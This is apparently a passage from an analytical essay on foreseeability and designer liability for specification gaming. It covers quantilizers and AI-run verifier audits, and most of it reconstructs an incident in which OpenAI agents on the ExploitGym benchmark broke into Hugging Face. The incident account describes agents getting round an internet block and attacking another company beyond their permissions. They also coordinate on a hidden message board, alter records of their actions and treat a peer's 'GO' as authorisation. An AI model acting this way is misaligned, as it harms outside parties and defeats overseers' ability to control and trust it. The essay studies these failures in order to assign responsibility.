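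Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In all three, the quantilizers did better by the true measure than systems that fully optimized the flawed score. They clearly beat plain imitation only at making a one-legged figure hop, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. So quantilizing is a reasonable way to avoid the worst results of a bad specification, but there is little evidence yet that it keeps much of the benefit of a strong search.

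### What an audit would have found

A designer should have foreseen any exploit that an affordable audit would have found, just as Miller's doctor should have checked the records. Rane would make investigation a legal duty. These studies suggest that the duty could involve giving a current model the verifier's code, having it attack several times, repairing the flaws it finds, and then running the attack again from scratch.

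Attacking a system to find its exploits is often cheap. Rajan's attacks and checks on the 49 SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model fees, plus a few hours of computing. By Learned Hand's formula, skipping an audit at that price would be negligent for almost any system that handles payments or drug doses. Repeating the attack is also worthwhile, since Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each of three runs but 35 across all three. Repairs cost more, as the 404 engineer-hours show, but a designer who can't afford to fix a flaw can still choose not to rely on the score.

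Audits could also make foreseeability measurable. After an incident, investigators could take the release version of the specification and audit it ten times, with the models and budget that a careful designer would have used then. If eight of the ten runs found the exploit, the designer has little excuse for missing it. If only one did, a designer who ran the audit once and saw nothing took reasonable care. This leaves less room for hindsight bias than asking a jury what would have seemed obvious. But the investigators would need models whose training data ended before the incident, and they would have to fix the budget before seeing any results.

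A clean audit excuses a designer only to the extent that the attacker tested the system well. An audit shows little if the designer used an old model or withheld code the attacker could have been given, as the 61 percent success rate against the supposedly robust KernelBench verifier demonstrates. Designers should also put more effort into auditing systems that can affect more. Some exploits will escape any audit a company could reasonably pay for, particularly on open-ended tasks, and for those the designer is responsible only for the decision to run the search.

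## What was foreseen before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents trying to score well on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published dates for much of what its staff saw beforehand, so readers can compare what people expected with what happened.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks from the University of California, Berkeley. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to get a hidden piece of data called a flag. As designed, the verifier checks that the agent has the right flag and that it got the flag through the intended weakness.

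### What people outside OpenAI expected

The ExploitGym team included the check on the method because they expected cheating. Jingxuan He, a member of the team, told Doan and Anderson of Bloomberg in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that they had assumed models would look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect this. Models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but only inside the test environment and its accompanying code repositories. The team had never seen a model attack another company to cheat.

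Wider warnings included a METR report from May that documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic had also reported agents escaping test environments to cheat. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. But Hugging Face said this after the attack, when the forecasts that came true are the easiest to remember.

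### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers both what the agents did and what staff noticed at the time, which were often different:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew then |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get round a block on internet access during training, and began leaving notes for one another | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed |
| By 26 May | Reached the internet despite the block. Some used Hugging Face users' credentials that they had found online | One team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
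| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced an alert to the test and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service that they had taken over | Responders found the takeover, closed the routes they knew about, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
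| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to connect the agents with the break-in |

OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

The June alert is the most awkward entry. Staff had traced it to the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the July takeover and were in charge when the tests restarted did not know the board existed. This may excuse those leaders individually, but it does less to excuse the company, which decides how its teams share warnings.

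OpenAI also ran the test without some of its usual protections. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had left out the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the monitors that read models' reasoning, which it used on much of its other work, did not run on these tests. Measuring how well a model can hack requires letting it try, which explains the missing filters but not the missing monitors, since people can watch a model's attempts without lowering its score.

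### Which parts were foreseeable

Much depends on the date from which one judges. The verdicts below are for 7 July, when the tests resumed.

| What happened | Verdict | Risk of hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tried to cheat on the test | Foreseen. The benchmark's authors had built a check for it. | Low. The check came first. |
| Agents got round the internet block | Foreseeable in kind, and one team had already seen it happen. | Low for the same reason. |
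| Impossible tasks drove agents further outside the rules | Foreseeable in kind. An impossible task had set off the attempt of 8 May. | Moderate. OpenAI measured the effect only afterwards. |
| OpenAI was slow to notice | Foreseeable in kind. The monitors were not running. | Low. |
| Agents entered another company's systems | Foreseeable in kind, from the use of other people's credentials in May. | High. That episode stands out because we know which company came next. |
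| Hundreds of agents joined forces, and some gave up their own chances to help | Probably in neither sense, though agents had exchanged messages since May. | Hard to say. |
| Agents attacked in order to beat a check that was not running | In neither sense. | Low. Even the investigators first assumed another motive. |

The last two rows come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they believed the verifier would also check their method, so they went to Hugging Face mainly to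 learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

OpenAI's version of the verifier did not check the method. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so the break-in gained them nothing.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, later listed five things she had been wrong about when she started. She had thought that a few agents had escaped separately and that they wanted the answers to the test. She was also surprised by how much the agents communicated, how far they would go to help one another, and how hard they worked to alter the records of what they had done. She already knew that the break-in had happened, which should have made its details easier to guess, so her mistakes are fairly good evidence that nobody could have described this incident in advance. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she had only early accounts to go on, and OpenAI's first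 statement had also said that the agents wanted the answers.

Hindsight is a bigger problem when judging the advice the on-call staff gave in June. It looks bad now, but judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had led to nothing serious, and OpenAI's report does not include that number. Letting the run continue may have been reasonable if one such alert in 500 led to anything serious, but it was reckless if one in five did. The July decision is easier to criticise, because by then responders had found that the agents had taken over an internal service.

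OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company has expanded its monitoring since July and used what it learned from the incident to make its reviews better at spotting this behaviour, so the claim doesn't show what its monitors in early July would have caught.

### Search that OpenAI had chosen to make strong

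The argument from search is right about this particular break-in, which no designer could have been expected to list in advance. By cooperating, the agents also searched more widely than any one agent's ability would suggest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

But OpenAI had decided how strong the search would be. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them far more reasoning than its products allow, and used a research model it had trained to be persistent. It also gave them tasks they may have had no honest way to complete. The benchmark's paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made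 up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI counted those tasks during its investigation, but the failures were already in its results. Someone who had counted the tasks in June could have predicted that persistent agents would spend a long time looking for another way to pass, without knowing what they would find.

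Yudkowsky's formal version of the argument, in which the AI picks the highest-scoring policy, fits this case badly. A designer who knew exactly how the verifier worked would have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop. The break-in did nothing for the score, so strictly speaking it was not an exploit. The agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them, and they broke in as part of a failed attempt to find an exploit. To foresee this, a designer would have had to consider what the agents might believe about the specification, as well as what it rewarded.

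### Whether the agents knew this was unwanted

The argument from intent fits these facts worst. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended weakness. In the transcripts they checked, agents often acknowledged that their actions were unintended, and the investigators found none that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

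METR had found that o3 could know what a designer wanted and still not act on it. OpenAI's agents did the same, with serious consequences for Hugging Face. Their behavior is also better evidence of this gap than o3's answers were, because the agents wrote about the limits of their task while working on it.

But the finding that agents knew their behaviour was unintended rests on scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't show what share of the 700 attackers knew. The investigators also left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that its summaries may have been too charitable.

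Some details favour the argument from intent. A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had suggested it accepted the veto. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions it uses in its products, which tell a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. If the result holds up, a model's understanding can greatly affect its behaviour when the designer states limits explicitly.

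The agents also took direction from one another. One had paused because the user had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face. When another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the first treated the message as authorisation. The argument from intent tends to leave out the possibility that a system good at working out what others want may still serve the wrong party.

### What OpenAI said about its own responsibility

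OpenAI's account of its part in the incident changed over five weeks. In its first statement, on 21 July, the company called the incident "unprecedented". A few days later, its president, Greg Brockman, described the attack as "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the 21 July statement was a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second.

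On 26 August OpenAI went much further. It wrote that "this incident should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings had contributed. In its post, OpenAI conceded that it was at fault for not responding sooner, writing that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report it published the same day says only that they "could have", which means that an earlier response was possible.

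The August post also calls reward hacking a problem that AI systems have had for years, and gives the boat from CoastRunners as an example. The July statement could still call the incident unprecedented, because it was describing one case of reward hacking rather than reward hacking in general.

Of the three positions, the one that holds designers answerable for foreseeable kinds of failure fits this record best. OpenAI could have seen that agents that had twice got past its barriers might do so again, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. It could have waited longer before restarting the tests, run its monitors on them, or cut the test environment off from any service with a route to the internet. It could also have told its own models to look for a way out before it restarted. The agents found a new route within about a day, so this search would probably have found one too.

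This view is weakest on how broadly to describe the failure. If the foreseeable failure was "models cheat on tests", the obvious precaution was to check their answers, which would not have protected Hugging Face. The agents broke in there because they believed such a check was already running. If the foreseeable failure was "agents escape from the test environment", the precautions would have protected outsiders, and OpenAI's experience in May and early July supports this description. Courts choose between such descriptions by asking what made the conduct careless, which here was restarting the tests without knowing whether the agents could still get out.

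This reasoning is much weaker for the weeks before 26 May, because OpenAI does not report that anyone had noticed the agents' behaviour by then. It is also harder to apply to individuals, because the team that saw the activity in May, the staff who let the June run continue and the leaders in charge in July each knew only part of what the company knew. OpenAI has accepted responsibility as a company, but it says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings.
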